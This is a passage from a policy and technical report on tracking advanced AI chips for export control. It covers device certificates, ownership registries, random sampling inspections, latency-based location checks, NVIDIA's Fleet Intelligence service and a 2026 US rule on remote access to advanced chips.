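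After the data centre sold GPUs 5 to 8, a delta certificate could record that four GPUs had left the server, but not where they went, because neither type of certificate has a field for the owner. The issuer is supposed to verify the changes, but the GPUs don't have to sign anything, so a careless reseller could copy the serial numbers from an invoice. Replacing the TPM is a reason to revoke the original certificate, so a motherboard repair could end the server's certificate history even if all its GPUs stayed in place.

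Owner-issued certificates involve the chip much more. In the Open Compute Project's draft, the operator sends the device a 32-byte nonce and asks for a certificate request for one of the device's keys. The device wraps the request and the nonce in a message signed with a key that the maker has already certified. The outer signature is needed because the standard command returns a request signed only by the key being certified, which doesn't show which device sent it. The operator then issues the certificate and loads it into the device. Several owners can have certificates on the same device, and a verifier can ask for the one it trusts.

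A data centre and its tenant could both use this arrangement, but it isn't ready to serve as an ownership register. The draft doesn't cover revocation, so a former owner's certificate could remain valid after a sale. Its sections on finding a device's keys and loading certificates are unfinished. The draft also relies on version 1.3 of SPDM, while the H100's reports use version 1.1, so an H100 would need at least new firmware.

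Ownership vouchers come closer to recording a sale. RFC 8366, an internet standard from 2018, defines a short file in which a maker assigns a device to an owner. The file contains the device's serial number and a certificate for the owner's network. When the device first starts, it checks the maker's signature and then trusts that network. The voucher also records whether the maker confirmed the ownership. "Verified" means it did, for example through its sales channels, while "logged" means it did little more than record the request. A registry should make the same distinction, because otherwise both kinds of entry would look equally reliable.

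FIDO Device Onboard, a standard from the industry group behind passkeys, lets owners transfer a device without involving the maker after the first sale. The maker signs a voucher that assigns the device to the first buyer's public key, that buyer signs it over to the next buyer's key, and so on. The device can stay in its box until the last owner switches it on, when it checks the whole chain of signatures. However, each transfer needs only the seller's signature, and the voucher identifies each owner by a key, which need not reveal the company behind it.

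For the example server, the best choice is a database that records each transfer as a statement signed by both parties. This design uses the chain of signatures from FIDO Device Onboard and adds the buyer's consent and legal name. The registry can attach the builder's platform certificate to the server's record as a parts list.

### Registry proposals from 2023 to 2026

The United States has collected similar information before. In 1996 it began requiring post-shipment reports on exports of certain high-performance computers, a rule that IAPS describes as no longer in use.

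Modern proposals for a chip registry began with treaties in mind. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to verify one another's promises about training large AI models. Inspectors would sample chips for evidence of past training, so they would need to know which chips each party owned. The paper proposes a "chip owner directory" that would begin at the factory, where each company that held the unfinished chips would be responsible for any that went missing. The directory would then link every finished chip's identifier to its owner and record later resale or damage. If an owner lost a large number of chips, the authorities would investigate.

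Later that year, CNAS applied the idea to export control. BIS would run the registry, owners would report when they resold, lost or destroyed chips, and every two weeks BIS would pick chips at random for inspection. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) formally proposed the registry and the inspections to BIS.

The case for a registry grew stronger as estimates of smuggling rose. In 2023, CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds or perhaps a few thousand controlled chips into China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand for 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS acknowledges that this estimate, which comes from a model built on press reports, is very uncertain. The report recommended that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export,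 re-export and change of ownership, which would supply most of a registry's entries without a new law.

Two other proposals would extend the registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chipmakers report their production volumes and sales to an international body, which could then compare the number of chips made with the number registered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require permission before a transfer instead of a report afterwards. Countries would have to give at least 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, even a domestic one, and wait for approval. They also couldn't destroy chips without oversight. The notice period would be awkward for repair centres, because the exception for urgent transfers covers only safety and security.

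By 2026, the registry had become a standard part of such plans. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found a chip location registry in seven. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates registries as feasible in the near term and compares them to the accounting system for nuclear material. Chips have one advantage over bulk uranium, because a chip can prove its identity to an inspector.

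To test the entries, Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS select serial numbers from its registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline would make it difficult to fetch a chip from China in time. They warn that an owner could send a replica or a different chip with a copied number. A signed answer from the chip would reveal either substitution, but the office would need a server that could run the GPU. The CNAS budget for mail-in inspections includes only a camera and a plug-in scanner.

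### Who should run the registry

NVIDIA could start a registry sooner than anyone else, because it made the keys and knows the first buyers. Intel's registration service already does part of this by checking every CPU in a new multi-socket server. But NVIDIA doesn't automatically learn about later sales, and it would have to report its own customers. Other companies might also object to giving a supplier or competitor a list of their clients.

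A government can require companies to provide the information a registry needs. BIS already has licence applications and export filings, but these show the total shipped to a customer, not what is in its data centre today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs either. The Data Center Validated End User programme comes close to what a registry needs. It requires foreign data centres with this special authorisation to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. BIS could extend that duty to other licence holders.

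A registry that included re-exports from third countries would still depend on foreign companies and governments, and BIS has few staff. Aarne and Grunewald propose in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that importers of certain goods hire private auditors accredited by BIS. These auditors could witness enrolments and repairs in Malaysia, though BIS would have to watch for auditors who were lenient with the companies paying them.

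Shavit argued for an international consortium because no single government could monitor the whole supply chain on behalf of all the others. Countries that distrust the United States would have more reason to accept the consortium's records, but they would first have to agree on how to set it up, which could take years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding. It says a group of US allies without China is more likely at first, and that this group includes all the main chip-producing countries.

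An international body would also have to deal with false entries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that governments may be able to make companies under their jurisdiction falsify records. Signed reports would limit falsification for chips in the registry, but not for chips that a government had kept out of it.

BIS is the most practical choice to run the registry for the example server because it issues the licence and can make registration a condition. NVIDIA supplies the sales data. BIS should keep the original reports and signed transfers so that an international body could check the signatures itself if it later took over the registry.

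### Objections and replies

Commercial secrecy is a serious concern, since a rival could use the registry to work out how many GPUs a company was buying. BIS already receives much of this information in export filings, which the US government keeps confidential. Registry entries could also be kept confidential, with each company able to see only its own. These protections may satisfy American exporters more than the Malaysian data centre, which would be giving a foreign government a list of its customers.

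Inspections raise the same concern. In the 1990s, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared they would expose its trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites that dispute and suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips or racks.

IAPS responds to privacy concerns by arguing that companies own almost all controlled AI chips, so a registry would rarely monitor individuals. It also notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already tracks some devices that contain radioactive material. The ownership argument works for the owner field but less well for the end-user field, because individuals can rent GPUs.

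CNAS would allow an exemption from random inspections for small purchases, for example of eight or fewer chips, as long as they remain a small part of the market. The example server has eight GPUs, so it would qualify. A smuggler could collect 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 such orders, so the registry should add up purchases by related companies before exempting any of them.

The registry itself would be cheap. IAPS expects exporters to have most of the data in their sales software already, and estimates that the work would take about one full-time employee per company. CNAS estimated that a pilot using BIS's existing inspectors would cost less than $1 million. A full programme with 500 inspections would cost about $10.9 million a year, including $9.9 million for 33 staff. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act didn't include the cost of running a registry, so Congress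 would have to provide more money for a programme of that size.

Chips already sold are the hardest to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million or so belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. A chip's address may be unknown even when its owner is known.

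*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a census based on makers' records and any existing government registries. H100s in service could enrol where they are by answering a challenge. Older GPUs such as the A100 probably couldn't, so their records would depend on stickers and invoices, and the registry should mark those records as less reliable.

Some owners would stay out of a census. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that a developer could combine registered GPUs with older, unregistered ones to exceed a legal limit on computing power unnoticed. The paper also gives a reason to register chips anyway, which is that training across scattered sites is less efficient and needs more hardware in total, and this is hard to find if the registry covers most of the supply. Old chips also lose value as new generations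 arrive, so the gap left by unregistered chips should shrink if new ones are reliably enrolled.

### How many GPUs to check

Suppose a larger site in Malaysia has 1,000 registered GPUs, of which 100 are gone. An inspector arrives without notice, picks 50 at random from the registry and asks each to answer a challenge with its network connections cut. The formula for dummy servers applies here too, so the chance that all 50 are present is about

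(1 − 100/1,000)⁵⁰ = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent.

The exact figure is slightly lower, 0.45 per cent, because the inspector doesn't pick the same GPU twice. If only 10 GPUs were gone, the same check would miss the loss about 60 per cent of the time.

CNAS applied the same reasoning to the world's whole stock of chips. To detect the loss of *N* chips out of *S* with confidence *p*, BIS would need about ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*) inspections. Detecting 10,000 missing chips out of one million with 90 per cent confidence would take about 229 inspections. Repeating the check every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, which CNAS rounds up to one chip in every 2,000.

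BIS would learn little about any one site from such a programme. At one inspection a year per 2,000 chips, the Malaysian site would have a GPU inspected about once every two years. BIS might learn that smugglers had taken 10,000 chips worldwide and still not know that 100 were missing from this site. BIS needs separate, larger samples for sites it considers risky.

The inspector also has to draw individual GPUs rather than whole servers. Starting six servers would let the inspector test 48 GPUs, but if the operator sold complete servers, 12 or 13 of the 125 are gone, and a sample of six would miss all of them slightly more than half the time. Fifty GPUs drawn separately would be spread over about 42 servers.

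A GPU may be missing because the site replaced it and forgot to report the change, so its absence doesn't prove diversion. If this happened to four or five GPUs during the year, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them about one time in five. The inspector should ask for the repair centre's signed receipt and have the replacement answer a challenge, then increase the sample if the operator can provide neither.

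## Adding location

The site field in the example server's registry record holds a street address in Malaysia, for which the only evidence is the operator's declaration. A latency check would add a measured limit on how far a GPU could have been from a known server when it answered a challenge, for example "within 800 km of Singapore at 14:05 on 3 March". This is less precise than the address but much harder to falsify.

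A registry should store the declared address and the location measurement in separate fields, because the measurement can contradict the address but can't confirm it. A GPU in a warehouse in Johor could produce the same result as one in the declared building in Kuala Lumpur. An export authority can often accept this imprecision, since it cares far more about whether the server is in China than about which Malaysian street it is on.

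### How a latency check works

GPS would be more precise, but its signals don't get through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours timing the chip's answers instead. For one of the eight GPUs, the check has six steps:

1. The registry sets up a landmark server, a computer whose location it has verified itself. In this example it is in Singapore.
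2. The landmark server sends the GPU a nonce and starts a clock.
3. The GPU signs the nonce and returns its answer.
4. The landmark server stops the clock when the answer arrives.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate chain to establish which GPU answered. The clock has already stopped, so this step can be slow.
6. The verifier converts the time into a distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for 100 km of distance:

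greatest distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 km

Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so an answer from there takes at least 3 ms. Guangzhou is about 2,600 km away, so an answer from there takes at least 26 ms. If the answer arrives in less than 26 ms, the GPU cannot be in Guangzhou.

Real responses take longer than the minimum because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delays. The GPU in Kuala Lumpur might respond in 8 ms, which gives a loose but still correct limit of 800 km.

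The registry has to base its threshold on the nearest place it wants to exclude. Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply that takes 23 ms would rule out Guangzhou, but the chip could still be in Sanya.

| Fastest answer | Greatest distance from Singapore | Sanya | Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 800 km | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 23 ms | 2,300 km | Possible | Ruled out |
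| 43 ms | 4,300 km | Possible | Possible |

One landmark server places the GPU within a circle, and the circle around Singapore also covers parts of Indonesia. With several servers, the GPU must be in the area where all the circles overlap. A second server in Kuala Lumpur would shrink the possible area considerably.

In a latency check, the chip has no data on its position and sends only a signed answer. The verifier works out the distance. Some press accounts make the method sound more exact than it is. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares it to Apple's Find My, which shows a lost phone on a map, and Infobae describes a processor that sends its position when it connects.

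### Added delay makes a chip seem farther away

An operator can easily delay an answer, for instance by holding it for 50 ms or routing it through a distant city. Judging by the timing, the GPU in Kuala Lumpur could then be thousands of kilometres away. But an operator in Guangzhou can't make a signal travel faster than light, so they can't make their GPU seem closer to Singapore than it is.

A fast answer is therefore evidence that the GPU is near the landmark server, but a slow answer isn't evidence that it is far away. A landmark server in Shanghai, for example, can't show that the GPU is outside China, because a slow answer could come from Malaysia or from a GPU across the street whose owner added a delay. The useful landmark servers are the ones near where the GPU should be.

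The registry can repeat the challenge many times and keep the fastest answer. Each answer gives a valid upper limit on the chip's distance, and the fastest gives the tightest limit. A few hundred attempts will usually include some with little delay from network traffic.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could also shorten response times with dark fibre, spare cable that a company can lease for private use. This would defeat a registry that based its threshold on ordinary internet delays. For example, if machines in Guangzhou usually answered in 45 ms, the registry might accept any response under 40 ms. A private line that cut the time to 30 ms would then pass, though it would fail a threshold based on the speed of light in fibre.

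Even that threshold assumes ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a chip in Guangzhou could in theory reply in about 17 ms over a straight chain of microwave links. Few smugglers would build one, but a cautious registry can allow 150 km of distance per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100. The 8 ms reply would then give a limit of 1,200 km, which still excludes Sanya and Guangzhou.

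All of this assumes that the timed answer comes directly from the GPU being checked. A relayed answer or a copied key would break that assumption. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying the GPU by its physical characteristics, because someone with physical access might extract the key.

### The cost of a slow signature

The measured time also includes the time the GPU takes to sign its answer. If signing takes 40 ms, the GPU in Kuala Lumpur needs at least 43 ms to answer. The formula then gives a limit of 4,300 km, so the check no longer rules out Guangzhou.

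Moving the landmark server closer doesn't help. If it stood in the same building as the GPU, the answer would still take 40 ms and the limit would still be 4,000 km.

The registry could subtract the signing time, but it has to subtract the shortest time in which the GPU can sign, not the average. Suppose signing takes between 30 and 40 ms. If the registry subtracted 40, a GPU in Guangzhou that signed in 30 ms would answer after 56 ms and appear to be within 1,600 km of Singapore, so the check would clear a smuggled GPU. If the registry subtracts 30, the limit for the same GPU is 2,600 km, which is correct. The limit for the GPU in Kuala Lumpur is at most 1,300 km, even when it signs slowly, so the check still works.

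The registry should ask NVIDIA for the minimum signing time for each model, because an operator may find settings that make the GPU sign faster than it did in the registry's tests. Every millisecond of error in this figure moves the distance limit by 100 km.

A better remedy keeps the signature out of the timed part of the exchange. The GPU and the landmark server first agree on a temporary secret, and the GPU uses its attestation key to prove that it is the one taking part. The server then starts the clock and sends a nonce, and the GPU answers with a short code computed from the nonce and the secret. Computing this code takes far less time than producing a signature. Afterwards the GPU signs a record of the exchange. Cryptographers call this a distance-bounding protocol. Stefan Brands and David Chaum published an early one in 1993.

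This would need new firmware, since the H100's current report puts the nonce, the measurements and the signature in one message. Avellar and Grunewald's plan includes a firmware update that would give each chip a dedicated secret key and a limited interface for answering landmark servers. They suggest storing the key in a TPM "or similar solution". But a server's TPM is usually on the motherboard, so if the TPM gave the timed answer, the check would locate the motherboard rather than the GPU. The temporary secret and the code that uses it should therefore stay inside the GPU.

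### What the tests have measured

Avellar and Grunewald describe a rudimentary but successful prototype of the method on the H100. Transformer reports that the prototype used landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' software in Google's data centres. A registry could therefore rent its first landmark servers, but it would then depend on Google for their locations. The prototype is evidence that an H100 can answer timed challenges, but neither account gives the signing time or the size of the error, so it is unclear how closely a registry could locate a chip.

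*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports measurements from a location test that used no vendor key. In June 2026, the researchers rented a machine with a B200 and timed its responses to RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices with registered locations. The machine did not respond to ordinary pings, so they timed a connection to one of its open network ports.

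Of the 169 devices that got an answer, one reported a response time of under a millisecond, although its registered location was much too far away for that. The researchers discarded this result, presumably because the device was not where its owner had said. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The nearest device measured 0.79 ms, which by itself means the machine was within 79 km of that device.

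A registry that relied on the discarded device alone would have recorded the B200 in the wrong place, with what looked like physical proof. Avellar and Grunewald describe how someone could cause the same problem deliberately by taking over a landmark server and reporting false times. A registry should require consistent results from several landmark servers under separate control.

The study's other runs show how much depends on having a landmark nearby:

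| Run | Devices that measured a time | Tightest single limit | Decoys ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169, one discarded | 79 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |

In the Sofia run, the measurements could not exclude Reykjavik, about 3,700 km away, and the researchers had to use the name of the machine's Bulgarian network operator to decide between the two cities. (They report 11 decoys and nine rejections, but their list contains only ten decoys, of which Reykjavik is the only one accepted.) The other decoys, such as Sydney, New York and Mumbai, are even farther from Sofia. A test with decoys this far away is a fair model of telling Malaysia from mainland China, but not of telling Malaysia from Thailand.

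A more important gap for a registry is that the timed answers came from the host machine's network software, not the GPU. The researchers link the GPU to the host through its memory-timing fingerprint, which they argue a stand-in elsewhere could not reproduce, but nobody timed how long the fingerprint took to arrive. Strictly, the study located a computer that reported containing the B200. The H100 prototype does return a signed answer from the GPU, but no accuracy figures have been published for it. A trial that timed signed answers from GPUs at known sites in South-East Asia would fill the gap and cost little.

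### What it would cost

IAPS estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop. It would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

CNAS's inspection programme works out at nearly $22,000 per inspection. One landmark server would cost about that much per year and could challenge thousands of GPUs every day.

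In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar conclusion. They judged latency checks and physical inspections the two best ways to verify where AI chips are. Latency checks were more cost-effective in a cost-benefit comparison, but CSET recommends adding a small number of inspections.

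Inspectors are still needed because they can open a box in a warehouse. A latency check on the example server works only once its GPUs are installed, switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald note that it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, which is when smugglers often divert chips.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, could become part of such a system. NVIDIA introduced the service in December 2025, made it generally available in May 2026 and charges nothing for it. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA, the agent collects data on power, temperature, utilisation, errors and the links between GPUs, and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. The agent only reads data and cannot change the server's settings. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, so customers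 can check what it sends.

Fleet Intelligence also obtains signed reports from the GPUs, daily or on demand. The agent passes them to NVIDIA's verification service, which returns a pass or a fail.

The service monitors Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, but it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The eight H100s in the example server are Hopper GPUs, so the service could show their temperatures, but the registry would have to collect their signed reports itself.

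#### The requirement of 30 November 2026

NVIDIA announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA presented the tool as a way to verify the location and identity of products for export compliance. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* adds that the location information is for US government audits. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers after shipment to check that the products are still there.

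Before the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region already had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. Partners get preferred access to NVIDIA's chips, which gives the company some leverage. According to the article, NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

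The announcement omitted much of the information that would be useful to a registry. NVIDIA gave no start date and didn't explain how it would verify locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also didn't disclose penalties or enforcement procedures, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. If the Malaysian data centre rents out its own GPUs, it may count as a neocloud, but the same server in a bank or a university would probably fall outside the requirement.

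NVIDIA says the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that NVIDIA didn't say how many GPUs the requirement applies to, so outsiders can't calculate the share covered. The 100,000 figure is equal to about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, although that count includes other makers' chips.

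#### What NVIDIA has documented about location

NVIDIA's technical description of Fleet Intelligence contains very little about location. Customers can view their GPUs by "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. The description doesn't mention latency or landmark servers, or explain who assigns machines to zones. The word "enrolled" suggests that the customer does, which would make a zone a declared site, like the address in the registry.

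The existence of the zones doesn't show that the software can detect where the hardware is, since software can display a label without measuring anything. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* made this unsupported inference in December 2025.

There is better evidence that NVIDIA has worked on measuring chip location. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an unnamed NVIDIA official said a feature then in development estimated a chip's location from delays in communication with NVIDIA-run servers. Other sources said the company had shown it privately. The feature was to come first to Blackwell chips as an optional update, and NVIDIA was looking into supporting Hopper and Ampere. Infobae says NVIDIA also confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was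 in.

These statements suggest that NVIDIA can probably perform some kind of latency check, but they don't establish whether the released service performs one or how well the check would resist a dishonest operator. Reading the agent's source code wouldn't fully answer these questions, because NVIDIA's servers could do the timing. Until NVIDIA publishes the method, a registry should treat a location from Fleet Intelligence as the operator's declaration. To accept it as a measurement, the registry would need at least the landmark server's position, the raw round-trip time and the signed answer.

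### Is it feasible?

The US chip industry has argued that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements may not work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another industry group, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the "burdensome" requirements and asked for a review of their technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

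But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that Infobae summarises, that when he discussed the technical details with NVIDIA's representatives, they said that of course they could do it. He said they never put this in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

Foster's account is weak evidence by itself. He wants the bill to pass, nobody has confirmed the conversation, and "it" could refer to any of several methods the Act would accept. The NVIDIA official's description of the delay-based feature independently supports the same conclusion. The announcement of 30 November also supports it, because a company would be unlikely to promise location checks for government audits if it thought they were infeasible.

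The association has a stronger case for the word "untested". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also argues that location methods can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale. The published trials covered a handful of machines whose operators weren't trying to cheat. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill* cites two sources who say that Google tracks its own AI chips across its data centres. That system is large, but Google both operates the chips and checks where they are.

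The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone has already timed a signed answer from a cooperative H100, so that is feasible. It is still unknown whether the same check would catch a well-funded smuggler. The natural way to find out would be a pilot in which a hired team tries to cheat. Supporters think the software could be ready quickly. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the chips already contain the necessary key, and IAPS estimates that a rollout could take as little as six months.

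Some of the industry's resistance is about trust more than engineering. Chinese regulators have questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors, and Transformer reports that the company worries about losing the trust of foreign customers. A latency check doesn't need a kill switch or access to the customer's data, but a buyer may not believe that. But Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get their GPUs approved.

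### Sites that an inspector has visited

A registry can also get locations from inspectors. In schemes such as Proof of Cloud, an inspector visits a data centre and links the hardware identifiers found there to the site. Anyone who later receives a signed report from that hardware can look up where the inspector saw it. This gives a building instead of a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, and it needs no new firmware.

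The inspector would disconnect the example server from every network, challenge its eight GPUs on site, and sign an entry recording their device identity keys, the coordinates, the rack position and the date. Avellar and Grunewald would add photographs with the time and place embedded in them. They also want the company to name its representatives before the visit so that the inspector can check their credentials. One of the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

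An entry for an Intel server should not rely on the PPID alone, because a factory reset would break the link to the inspected site.

Even a careful inspector can confirm the location entry only for the time of the visit. Someone could move the server the next morning, and its GPUs would still sign valid reports from the new location.

Cameras can supplement inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and nuclear inspectors can also use laser scanners that detect movement across a virtual boundary. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar system for data centres, in which each camera would have its own signing key and be in view of another camera. Where permanent cameras aren't practical, an auditor can direct a live video tour and ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. These requests have to be unpredictable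 because the main threat is software that generates fake video in real time.

An auditor could also use the tour to check that the GPUs on screen hold the keys that are answering. The auditor picks a server and asks the staff to unplug its network cable. Its eight GPUs should stop answering at that moment and start again when the cable is plugged back in. An accomplice could imitate this by switching eight distant GPUs off and on at the same moments, so the test can supplement a visit but not replace it.

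Latency checks work well at inspected sites, because the inspector can measure a baseline. Suppose that while the inspector stands next to the server, its fastest answer to Singapore takes 8 ms, after subtracting the signing time. If the fastest answer a month later takes 34 ms, the server may have moved, or the data centre may have changed its network provider. The registry can ask for an explanation and a video tour, and send someone if these are unsatisfactory. If the time is still 8 ms, the server could have moved to another building in the region, but not to Guangzhou.

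The registry should keep enough detail to recalculate each limit later:

| Field | Declared site | Inspected site | Latency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Street address | Coordinates and rack | Landmark server's position and greatest distance |
| Who vouches for it | Operator | Inspector | Whoever runs the landmark server |
| Time | Date of the declaration | Date of the visit | Time of the answer |
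| Evidence | Operator's signature | Signed reports, photographs | Signed answer, raw round-trip time, signing time subtracted, signal speed assumed |

### When a chip does not answer

If a GPU doesn't answer a challenge, the registry can record only that no valid answer arrived. The GPU may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, packed for shipping or behind a recently reconfigured firewall. The operator may have removed the software that passes on the challenges, or may refuse to cooperate. The landmark server has no data that would distinguish these cases.

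The last measurement becomes less useful the longer the GPUs go without answering. A cargo plane could fly the server from Kuala Lumpur to Guangzhou in about four hours. If the GPUs answered at noon and haven't answered again by evening, the noon result no longer rules out any place in China. Even two good answers a month apart don't show where the GPUs were in between. The registry should therefore choose when to send challenges, and send them often and at random times. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS ask exporters or end users to start the checks, but a dishonest operator could use any advance notice to prepare.

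The number of GPUs that go silent together can help the registry work out why. At the replacement rate seen at the US supercomputing centre, about 0.45 per cent a year, a server with eight GPUs would lose one roughly every 28 years. If one GPU stops responding while the other seven continue, it has probably failed. If all eight stop at once, separate faults are very unlikely, and the registry should suspect a power cut, a network problem or a move. If every server at the site stops too, the most likely explanation is an outage, which a call to the data centre's network provider can confirm.

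The operator should get a short period, perhaps 48 hours, to restore the connection, and then have to show the server on a live video tour. An inspector should visit if the tour doesn't take place or the GPUs still don't answer during it. Meanwhile, the registry should list the GPUs as "not answering since" a given date and keep the last measured distance with its time. Marking them as "diverted" would put a smuggling allegation on the record of a company whose router had failed, while leaving them "in service" would let an operator who had sold the server keep a clean record by unplugging it first.

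## Recording end use and remote users

All eight GPUs in the example server could answer every challenge on time from the right building in Malaysia, even if a company that can't lawfully buy them used them all month. The company could rent the computing power, log in over the internet, upload its data and download the results.

For years, US rules appeared to restrict buying advanced chips but not renting their computing power. An exporter needs a licence to supply these chips to a company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever the chips are going (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But the 2023 version of that rule didn't expressly mention rented computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and demand moved to data centres in neighbouring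 countries. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that the Chinese company ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds, and that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, partly for Chinese companies.

### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Companies have to comply now, although BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule adds two licence requirements that affect the example server.

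Under one rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if somebody files regular reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes monthly reports by the recipient, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes reports by whoever exports or transfers the chips. Transfers within these countries also need a licence, so the data centre couldn't sell GPUs 5 to 8 to another Malaysian company with two signatures alone.

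The other requirement depends on the data centre's customers and applies worldwide. It is in a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. The table combines the official text with Morrison Foerster's account of the details:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which hardware? | Chips under code 3A090, except separate high-bandwidth memory; computers under 4A090; related items, software and technology |
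| Which customers? | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo |
| How much computing power? | More than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" at one data centre or several linked ones |
| Who needs a licence before a shipment? | Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the hardware and knows of the restricted use |
| Who needs one if the use changes later? | The owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer |
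| What about existing services? | The data centre must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions |
| What is exempt? | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |

Country Group D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The rule applies however small the share of US content, so a foreign company can't avoid it by building a few US chips into its own server.

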